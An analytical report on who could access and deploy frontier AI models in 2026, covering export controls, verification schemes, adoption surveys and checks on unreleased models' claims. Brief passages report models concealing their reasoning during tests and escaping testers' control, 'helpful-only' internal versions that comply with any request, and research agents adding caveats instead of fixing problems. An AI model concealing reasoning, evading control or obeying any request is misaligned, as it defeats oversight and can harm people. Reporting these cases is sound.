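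More than 100 security researchers objected publicly that the ban was hindering legitimate defensive work, according to Cyber Security News (2026). In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports for the German broadcaster DW that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that month at the US government's request.

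According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, on 26 June. It lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic conceded that a new classifier, added to block the reported trick, also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The weaker model now answered those requests, so subscribers had slightly less access to Fable 5 than before.

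### What the trusted-access schemes require

In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's short list of partners with OpenAI's plan to give more people access and verify their identities. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its own verification scheme to three tiers, and the two schemes now look very similar.

Under the current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual researcher on a paid plan can apply for the lowest of three tiers, Defense Access, with a government-issued photo ID and possibly a live selfie. This tier includes the latest Mythos model, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. The middle tier, Red Team Access, covers authorised simulated attacks and is open only to organisations, with at most 75 users each. They must run background checks, control the devices their staff use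 and show evidence of their testing work. The highest tier covers tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with at most 25 users per organisation. Anthropic and the US government review every application for this tier together.

OpenAI calls its scheme Daybreak. Individuals can apply for the Blue tier but not for the Red tier, which is for approved organisations. Some of those organisations can then seek separate approval to use a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. A contract or purchase doesn't guarantee admission, and members can't resell their access or build it into a product for customers. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, an individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key. The scheme isn't available in every region. Blue members get fewer refusals on some models, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard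 safeguards for them.

In both schemes, the developer decides who can use the model, although the US government has a say in access to Anthropic's top tier. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators run such tiers instead, which would leave the model itself unchanged.

### Is access narrowing?

Leicht expects access to the best models to become scarce and selective for anyone outside a small American circle. He gives three reasons that reinforce one another. Developers will hold back dangerous abilities and restrict customers who might copy a model by training on its answers. Computing power is limited, so serving each new user costs the developer money, which was hardly true of ordinary software. Once the US government has a say in who gets a model, it may use that power in trade disputes or to favour American companies. Outsiders might wait months for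 a new model and then get it only through restricted products.

Leicht wrote when it was unclear what the US government would do. The June order supports his third point, because the government could cut off every foreign user at once. Sobhan reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Fable 5's temporary inclusion in subscriptions also fits Leicht's point about computing power.

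His prediction about prices has held up less well. He argued that falling costs would make last year's abilities cheap but would not make "Mythos 2" cheaper than Mythos. Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview and, by Anthropic's account, matched or somewhat exceeded it. Fable 5.2 now costs 68% less per token than Mythos Preview did in April, though the cost of a whole job may have fallen by more or less than that, because models differ in how many tokens they use. About fifty organisations had a Mythos-class model in April, and by the second week of June any paying subscriber could use one with safeguards. Individual researchers can now apply for a version with fewer safeguards.

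Open-weight models are harder to assess. No government can recall a file that people have already downloaded, and sometimes more than one model has the abilities involved. When Anthropic examined the report behind the June order, it found that Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, could find the same flaws as Fable 5 and produce the same demonstration attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also named the other models, which anyone could try. Leicht would reply that such models trail the frontier by six to nine months, and that a company defending itself against hackers needs the best model available. That need is plausible for a bank but much less so for a translator. On the evidence of 2026, outsiders wait longer than insiders and can lose their access overnight, but more of them can use a strong model than could in April.

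### Who "has" the model

The June order changed who could use the model behind Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without changing its weights, so it is a useful test of what "have" means. The table compares what five parties had on the day after the launch and on the day after the order. The last row is for a resident of a country where Anthropic offers no service.

| Party | 10 June 2026 | 13 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
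| Anthropic, the developer | The weights, and use of the model with or without safeguards | The weights, but foreign employees may not use the model |
| Glasswing partner | Use of Mythos 5, including its hacking skills, for defensive work, but no weights | Anthropic's other models only |
| Paying subscriber | Use of Fable 5 up to a limit, with Opus 4.8 answering on hacking and most biology | Opus 4.8 and other earlier Claude models |
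| Free user | Other Claude models, but not this one | No change |
| Resident of a barred country | No permitted use of any Claude model, but any open-weight model they can run or rent | No change |

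## Deployment, and what missing economic effects show

Deployment means putting a model to work on real tasks, which is different from having access to it. A Glasswing partner that received Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 had access whether it used the model on its code that afternoon or left it untouched until Anthropic switched it off three days later. Surveys, usage records and job statistics are evidence about deployment. Sceptics often use them to judge capability too, arguing that if AI were as good as its makers say, the economy would already look different.

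### Deployment, adoption and depth of use

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only inside the organisation that created it. The system must already be doing useful work, so an unfinished tool doesn't count. In external deployment, people outside the developer use the model. A person or organisation adopts a model when they start using it for real tasks, and depth of use is how much of their work they give it.

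Each of these can happen without the next. OpenAI used an unreleased model to find its Navier–Stokes proof, which is internal deployment without external deployment. A company on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan could pay for GPT-6 Astra and never switch it on. Another company might adopt AI but use it only to draft advertisements.

### What developers do with their own models

A developer's staff may have a more capable system than its customers, even when both systems are built on the same model. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Companies may also let an internal model read private code, change experimental code or start training runs, while a customer's chatbot has no such access to the developer's computers.

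Kwon and Casper worry that the law may miss companies' internal use of AI systems. They examined the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the AIREA bill before the US Congress, as they stood in January 2026. Regulators could enforce AIREA only against systems that a company had released externally. The two state laws mention internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. The EU Act seems to cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, unless the company built it solely for scientific research.

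Timing is another gap. Regulators expect products to arrive in versions they can assess one at a time, but a company can keep retraining an internal system and connecting it to others. Both state laws require a quarterly summary of internal use but don't specify which changes require an update between summaries.

The remaining gap is in information, and it matters most for arguments about who has advanced AI. When a company sells a model, users complain about it, journalists write about it and researchers test it. Outsiders know little about a model used only internally, beyond what the company chooses to tell them. AIREA would let regulators demand code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Outsiders who see no sign of a powerful internal system therefore can't conclude much about whether one exists.

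Many researchers expect companies and governments to keep more of the best systems for internal use. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. When asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, 20 gave a clear answer. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. The paper's abstract gives a higher count, 17 of 25, for a looser prediction that companies or governments would increasingly reserve such systems for themselves.

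Those who expected secrecy mostly argued that a company would not want to speed up its competitors, or that it would gain more by using scarce computing power for its own research. One guessed that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. A start-up founder countered that "holding a model back is expensive" because the laboratories need to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors growing revenue.

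These predictions come from only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited, and people who think a lot about AI automating research were probably more likely to accept. Events in the following year didn't clearly match either camp's predictions, since OpenAI sold Astra to ordinary subscribers within days of launch while it had a stronger, unreleased model.

### OpenAI's research agents

OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the coding agents deployed inside the company, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, finished research tasks on their own. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

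The rate varies widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives OpenAI's rates for broader categories from August to October as 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

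The 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, not of all research. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If they had learned to hand over the tasks that agents do well, the rate would rise even if the model stayed the same. The shift could also hide progress, because OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report, in September, found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work than before. It also found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the preceding six months.

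The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of these agents a day in October, at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Yet the researchers who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all of its central ideas. Some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and one credited it with key insights.

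### How many people and firms use AI

Surveys of American businesses and workers give very different estimates of AI adoption. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three surveys from the end of 2025. They put adoption at 18%, 41% and 78%, and all three figures may be about right.

The 18% comes from the Census Bureau, which counts every firm once. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, so tiny firms dominate the result. The 78% comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which weights each firm by its number of employees. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of the workforce, and they are the most likely to use AI. If nine firms have one employee each, another has 91, and only the large firm uses AI, then 10% of firms have adopted it, but 91% of workers are at a firm that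 has. Most of those 91 people may never have used it. The 41% comes from asking workers whether they themselves use generative AI in their jobs.

The wording of survey questions also affects measured AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use in any business function, and the rate among manufacturers rose by 7.5 percentage points, to more than double the old figure. Part of the apparent growth between surveys before and after the change therefore comes from the new wording.

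More recent figures show steady growth. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts adoption at 19.8% of firms in early May, with 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. By December, Goldman Sachs estimated from the same survey that 25% of business establishments used AI, according to International Business Times UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs Against 319,000 Data Centre Construction Jobs* (2026). Gallup, a polling company, surveys workers rather than firms. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports its second-quarter results, and Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports its third-quarter results.

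| What the figure counts (United States) | When | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | December 2025 | 18% | Allen |
| Firms using AI | May 2026 | 19.8% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Business establishments using AI | December 2026 | 25% | International Business Times UK |
| Workers at a firm that uses AI | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| Workers who use generative AI in their job | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
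| Workers who use AI in their job | April–June 2026 | 52% | Semafor |
| Workers who use AI in their job | July–September 2026 | 53% | Kemp |
| Workers who use AI in their job every day | July–September 2026 | 16% | Kemp |

Most of this use is shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a longer Census questionnaire that about 117,000 businesses answered between November 2025 and February 2026. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Their workers mainly used it to write and edit, search for information and analyse documents. Only about one business in ten responded, so the firms that did may not be typical.

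The same survey found that workers used AI in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms had adopted it in a business function. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, workers sometimes use AI without the firm formally deciding to adopt it, and some firms adopt AI without their workers using it for their own tasks. A manager and an employee of the same company could therefore honestly give a surveyor opposite answers.

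Kemp reports that heavier users told Gallup they spend less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in mental effort or in how much they work with other people. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, adds that AI users are more likely to have had good jobs already. Some of the benefit they report may therefore come from the kind of work they do, since an analyst who can choose how to work can save more time with a chatbot than a cashier can.

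### The capability overhang

OpenAI calls the gap between what models can do and what people do with them the "capability overhang". In *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), George Osborne, who runs the company's work with governments, estimates that a typical power user draws on about seven times as much of the models' "thinking capabilities" as a typical user. Among more than 70 countries with heavy ChatGPT use, some use three times as much per person as others, and income alone doesn't explain the difference. Osborne warns that countries that fall behind may find it hard to catch up.

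Others in the industry made the same argument that winter. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, said workers give models tasks that are either too small, such as a simple search, or too big, such as a billion-dollar problem. He called the gap between what models can do and how people use them "the biggest story in AI in 2026", according to Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026). The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* reports similar views from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI's head of products, Fidji Simo.

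OpenAI has a commercial interest in the diagnosis that customers get little from a model because they use it badly. The remedy would be to use the model more, and OpenAI charges for that use. The Decoder reports that the company was considering plans costing up to $20,000 a month.

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI and has no model to sell, makes a stronger version of the claim. In *The Overhang* (2026), he argues that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are already good enough to transform large parts of the economy, and can reliably do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed". He asked Fable 5.1 to reconstruct the novelist Umberto Eco's Milan library in three dimensions. The model could not find a floor plan, so it worked from a dozen videos, photographs of the bookcases and two catalogues. It read the spines frame by frame, placed about 5,000 books among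 27,000 shelf slots, and marked each one as certain, a guess or unknown.

This is good evidence that some people leave much of a model's ability unused, since any subscriber with the same model could have tried something similar and few would think to. But Mollick did a good deal of work to keep the model "properly guided", and an employer deciding whether AI can replace an archivist would need to know how much.

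OpenAI's sevenfold figure is weaker evidence, because it measures how much reasoning people use, not how much they could benefit from. A smelter uses far more electricity than a bakery, but that doesn't show that the bakery uses too little. To find out whether typical users are missing something, someone would have to give a model the tasks they now do by hand and check the results.

### The argument from missing effects

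Sceptics look at the same low use and draw the opposite conclusion. Their argument runs:

1. If an AI system could do most of the work that people are paid for, we would see large effects on output and jobs.
2. We do not see such effects.
3. So no AI system can do most of the work that people are paid for.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of its premises. It applies only to claims of that size. A model that was merely excellent at translation would have a much smaller economic effect, and the absence of that effect from the national accounts would prove nothing.

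Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think we would not see the economic effects of advanced AI, at least for a long time. In a 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that an invention affects the economy only once people across the economy have adopted it, which took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Companies must first build useful products on top of the models, workers must learn to use them, organisations must change how they operate, and governments and professions must settle laws and norms. How fast this happens depends on people and institutions, however quickly the technology improves.

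They also doubt that sudden mass unemployment would follow even if a system met OpenAI's Charter definition by outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". When a machine takes over a task, the task gets cheaper and people move to work that machines don't yet do. Because the valuable tasks keep changing, a machine could outperform people at most of today's without leaving most people jobless.

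This is a strong objection to the first premise, especially for the newest models. Many of the surveys predate Astra, and a hospital that wanted to reorganise itself around Astra would still be in the early stages of planning.

Slow diffusion is a better explanation of missing economic effects for some AI systems than for others. Factories had to rebuild their production lines to benefit from electric motors, but people use chatbots on the phones and computers they already own. The more general a system is, the less its users should have to change how they work. Companies already know how to hire a remote worker, brief her and pay her for the result. A system that could do everything she does could read the company's manuals, ask questions and fit into the existing routine. Laws, distrust and a shortage of computing power might still slow its adoption, but companies would have little need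 to redesign work around its weaknesses. If firms have to spend years redesigning their work before an AI system is useful to them, that is some evidence that the system isn't general.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept much of this. They think an improved version of OpenAI's o3, the model that prompted their essay, could meet some definitions of AGI and still fail badly at many real tasks. They believe that diffusion is slow and that the systems have serious limits, so people who quote them to support the claim that AGI already exists unnoticed are using only the point about diffusion.

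AI's economic effects are easiest to find inside the companies that build it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal work. According to Infobae, it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, meaning that it could do most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision.

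In the wider economy, the signs are fainter and harder to interpret. International Business Times UK reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 announced job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first 11 months of 2026. Employers choose which reason to give, and blaming AI may please investors more than blaming falling sales. But these counts also leave out firms that stop hiring. American unemployment in November was 4%, and in the Census survey of the previous winter, only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment.

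Goldman Sachs also estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs above the industry's normal trend since 2022. These jobs are a real economic effect of AI, but they come from spending on the technology and would pay the same even if the models were useless, so they aren't evidence of whether the technology works.

So the second premise is true if it means that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but not if it means that AI has had no effect. The sceptic needs only the claim about transformation, so the argument depends on the first premise and on how much time one allows for diffusion.

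### More code, fewer extra products

Programming is the best field for seeing how AI's effect shrinks between the person who uses it and the final product, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra code was apparently no worse than the old, at least in ways that lead people to remove it.

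The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match.

The two numbers could both be right. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time spent on a release, and that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase). The other 64%, such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and talking to customers, takes as long as before. A release then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of the old time, so a team can finish about 1.3 times as many. The 36% is chosen to fit and the real process is messier, but a large gain in one step can easily lead to a small gain overall.

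The sceptic's argument depends on why the other steps did not speed up. If the models could review code and choose products well but firms insisted on having people do it, slow diffusion would explain the missing releases. If the models did these things badly, the missing releases would be evidence against their generality, though not against their skill at coding. Demirer, Musolff and Yang's totals are consistent with both explanations. Growth in downloads was also weak, possibly because some of the extra software was of little use to anyone.

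### Telling unused ability from missing ability

Low use can also be a sensible response to an unreliable system. Suppose a task would take a person *H* hours, an agent completes it with probability *p*, and checking the agent's work takes *c* hours. If the agent fails, the person has to do the task from scratch. The expected time with the agent is *c* + (1 − *p*)*H*, so the agent saves time only if *c* is less than *pH*. For a three-hour task, checking has to take less than about 41 minutes at OpenAI's March success rate of 23%, and less than about 83 minutes at October's 46%.

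A programmer who can run automated tests in five minutes should have used the agent in March. A lawyer who has to reread every cited case might reasonably have waited until October, or might still be waiting. Neither misunderstands the technology. The calculation leaves out the agent's price and the damage from uncaught mistakes, which would make the lawyer more cautious still. Infobae reports that OpenAI's own staff complain of "AI slop" that needs close review.

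To tell whether AI systems are capable but unused or simply not capable enough, it helps to look at people who face hardly any barriers to adopting them. OpenAI's researchers face about as few as anyone. They have permission, enormous budgets, long experience and strong reasons to want the agents to succeed. Slow diffusion doesn't explain why their agents fail at 54% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Some failures may come from poor instructions or missing permissions, but a good part must come from the limits of the system.

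A direct test measures the work a model can produce, whether or not the model has been widely adopted. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in an October 2025 paper of the same name, gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An agent's score is the share of projects in which its result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic published scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

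Timid managers and slow regulators can't explain the 2.5% score. It would have been strong evidence against a claim in October 2025 that an AI able to do freelancers' work already existed and businesses had simply failed to adopt it. A better harness might have raised the score, but it would have had to raise it a great deal to support that claim. Astra's result also provides some of the human comparison that was missing when Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Astra matched the professional on about one project in five, which is well short of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

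By November 2026, Fable 5.2 matched the professional on two projects in five, and slow adoption is now a serious explanation of why people still do work of that kind. It fell short on most projects, so the sceptic is still right that AI cannot replace freelancers in general. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, while the share of American businesses using AI rose from about 18% to 25% over roughly the same period. The overhang for freelance work was probably small in January, when OpenAI began to promote the idea, and it is larger now.

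Freelance projects have a brief and a deliverable, but other work is less well defined. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues describe a direct test of such work in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down the questions their papers answered, then gave those questions to frontier AI agents, with thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

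According to the logs, the agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them because of results from poor or artificial data. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of changing course. They stopped with more than half of the budget for model use unspent and hours left. These failures are unrelated to diffusion. However, two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

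OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published on 2 December, found that business users were sending three times as many requests to large reasoning models as seven months earlier. Use of frontier models grew faster where they had made larger gains on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. This suggests that habit and ignorance were not the only things holding people back. Some of those who ignored the earlier models had probably judged them correctly. But this is only an association, and the publicity a model gets for improving at something could also increase its use.

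Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports why firms in the state, whose results closely track the national ones, don't use AI. Among businesses with no plans to use it in the next six months, 63% said it did not apply to what they do. About 22% cited a lack of knowledge, 22% privacy or security, and only 7% cost. This suggests that price is not the main obstacle, but "not applicable" is hard to interpret. A roofing company that gives this answer may be right that a model can't repair roofs, but its owner may also spend hours on quotes and invoices that a model could prepare in minutes. The only way to find out is to try a model on some of the company's recent paperwork.

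## Testing claims about models that outsiders cannot use

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more capable than the ones they sell. Nobody outside the two companies can try these models. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, according to Daily Sabah. Many employees doubted that the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that some models concealed their reasoning during tests, and that testers sometimes could not control them.

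OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold models back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Neither reported response addressed the size of the gap, and a company with only a slightly better model could have said the same things.

With so many sources, it is unlikely that one disgruntled employee misled Axios. The report is good evidence that both companies have stronger internal models and that their staff are worried about them. But "far more capable", the wording in Business Today's summary, could mean a few months of ordinary progress or something much larger, and the lead could be limited to a few fields such as mathematics and hacking. Because the sources are anonymous, readers also can't tell how many had used the models and how many had heard about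 them from the same colleagues.

An unreleased model may be only somewhat better than the public one. In August, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. The company had no plans to release Model 2 and called it one of many exploratory versions. Anthropic was therefore withholding a stronger model in August, but the improvement was fairly modest. That may not be true of the models that Axios's sources had in mind in November.

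### How much more insiders know

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has published an estimate of how useful AI companies' inside information is. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders, writing in Buck's voice, compare two ways he could learn more. He could join a leading AI company and learn everything an employee normally learns, or he could have a crystal ball that shows him what he will know *n* months from now. His median guess is that the two would be equally useful to someone trying to make AI go well if *n* were 2.5. The employees he asked gave similar answers.

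The 2.5-month estimate covers all useful information, so it doesn't measure how far ahead internal models are. Buck thinks the most important part of that information is how companies train their models to behave well. He also hears a lot of industry gossip, so someone new to the field would learn more from the job than he would.

Buck thinks employees usually learn about new capabilities only slightly before everyone else, because competition pushes companies to release models quickly. He gives two exceptions: the long wait for GPT-4, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which the company kept secret for about ten months. He expects the gap to widen again if one company gets far enough ahead to stop worrying about its rivals.

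When Buck wrote, Anthropic still had no plans to release Mythos. By the autumn, outsiders were waiting longer for access to new models. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September, and Axios still described the model behind it as unreleased 11 weeks later. Outsiders knew about the model throughout those weeks, so their access lagged further behind than their knowledge.

Insiders can also be wrong about their own models. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Weil's colleagues had repeated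 his claim, so agreement among insiders didn't show that it was true. Bloom could correct them because they had specified the problems.

### Ranking the evidence

The following are the main kinds of evidence for the claim that a hidden model is far ahead of the public ones, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders' statements | That a stronger model exists, and what staff think of it | How much stronger it is, and at what |
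| The developer's own scores | How the model did on a named test | Whether the developer picked a flattering test or harness |
| Outputs that anyone can check | That the result is correct | How much people helped, how often the model failed, and whether a public model could do the same |
| Tests by outside evaluators with access | How often the model succeeds under known conditions | Whatever the evaluators had no time or permission to test |
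| Attempts to repeat the result with public models | Whether the hidden model is ahead on that task | Whether better elicitation would close the gap |
| Later release of the same model | Almost anything that users care to test | Whether the released version is the one the developer described |

An output that outsiders can check is better evidence than a score reported by the developer, because they don't have to trust the developer to accept it. Attempts to repeat the result with public models are better evidence still, because the claim is about how the hidden model compares with them. An impressive proof shows that the hidden model is good, but not how good the public models are.

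As with any test of capability, attempts to reproduce a hidden model's result with a public model are more informative when they succeed. If the public model produces the same result without help from the published answer, the hidden model has no lead on that task. A careful study by an outside evaluator is therefore stronger evidence than one person's failed weekend attempt, whatever the table suggests.

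Once a company has published a proof, a public model with web search can look it up, and later models may have it in their training data. A fair attempt at the proof needs a model that was trained before publication and has no internet access.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They make up 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, one family can include a main theorem, its consequences and alternative proofs. This makes 372 a better count of the achievements than 722. Some families solve a problem and others only make progress on one.

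OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9%, which is very high for research mathematics, but this figure is rough. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough, so the model may have solved other problems that OpenAI left out. Counting only complete solutions would lower the rate.

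The number of problems attempted matters first to anyone who wants to use the model. A mathematician who heard only about the 372 successes might expect the model to solve her own problem. If her problem is typical of the 4,000 attempted, the model has about a nine in ten chance of failing.

The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If the failed attempts used as much, the total was equivalent to about 32 hours for each family of results OpenAI published (4,000 ÷ 372 × 3).

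The denominator matters most when testers compare the hidden model with a public one. If the two are equally good, and each would solve 9% of the problems with luck alone deciding which ones, the public model will solve only about 35 of the 372 problems that the hidden model solved. If testers use only those 372 problems, the hidden model will look ten times as good because they were chosen from its lucky successes. In practice, some problems are easier for every model, so the distortion would be smaller. To avoid it, testers also need the problems that the hidden model failed to solve. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish these, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

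Infobae also reports that several mathematicians suspect the model generated some of the questions itself, because they are so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, some of the 4,000 are not problems that people had tried and failed to solve.

Many of the manuscripts come with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. By the repository's count, about 42% of the main results have such code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, puts the share at about 45% of the papers. Lean confirms that the code proves the statement written in it, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the one in the paper.

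Xena gives an example of how a theorem's statement in Lean can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. A version that doesn't exclude zero is therefore false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, and some of the formalisations were probably unfinished when it published them.

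The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. None of the withdrawn papers had Lean code. Sutherland expects most of the unformalised papers to be right or fixable, but he also expects some serious errors.

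The proofs are easier to check than the account of how the model produced them. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating that claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families but withheld the prompts. The finished proof might look the same whether the prompt was just "prove this" or included a page of expert hints.

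Solving open problems no longer proves that a model is ahead of the public ones. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI's release, Meta said its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window. Five results with human co-authors are far fewer than 372 families, so the evidence for a lead is the number of OpenAI's results and how little help its model apparently had. Measuring any lead would require running the best public models on all 4,000 problems.

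### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had found with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean code because a written draft would have run to more than 250,000 pages.

Outsiders checked it within a day, and they didn't need Claude to do so. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

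1. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it there.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof-checking programs, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

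Two of the checking programs come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. The checkers also worked on an inert copy, so any malicious code in the original files couldn't affect them. Very few claims about an AI system's work have been tested so thoroughly, and this test required no cooperation from Anthropic.

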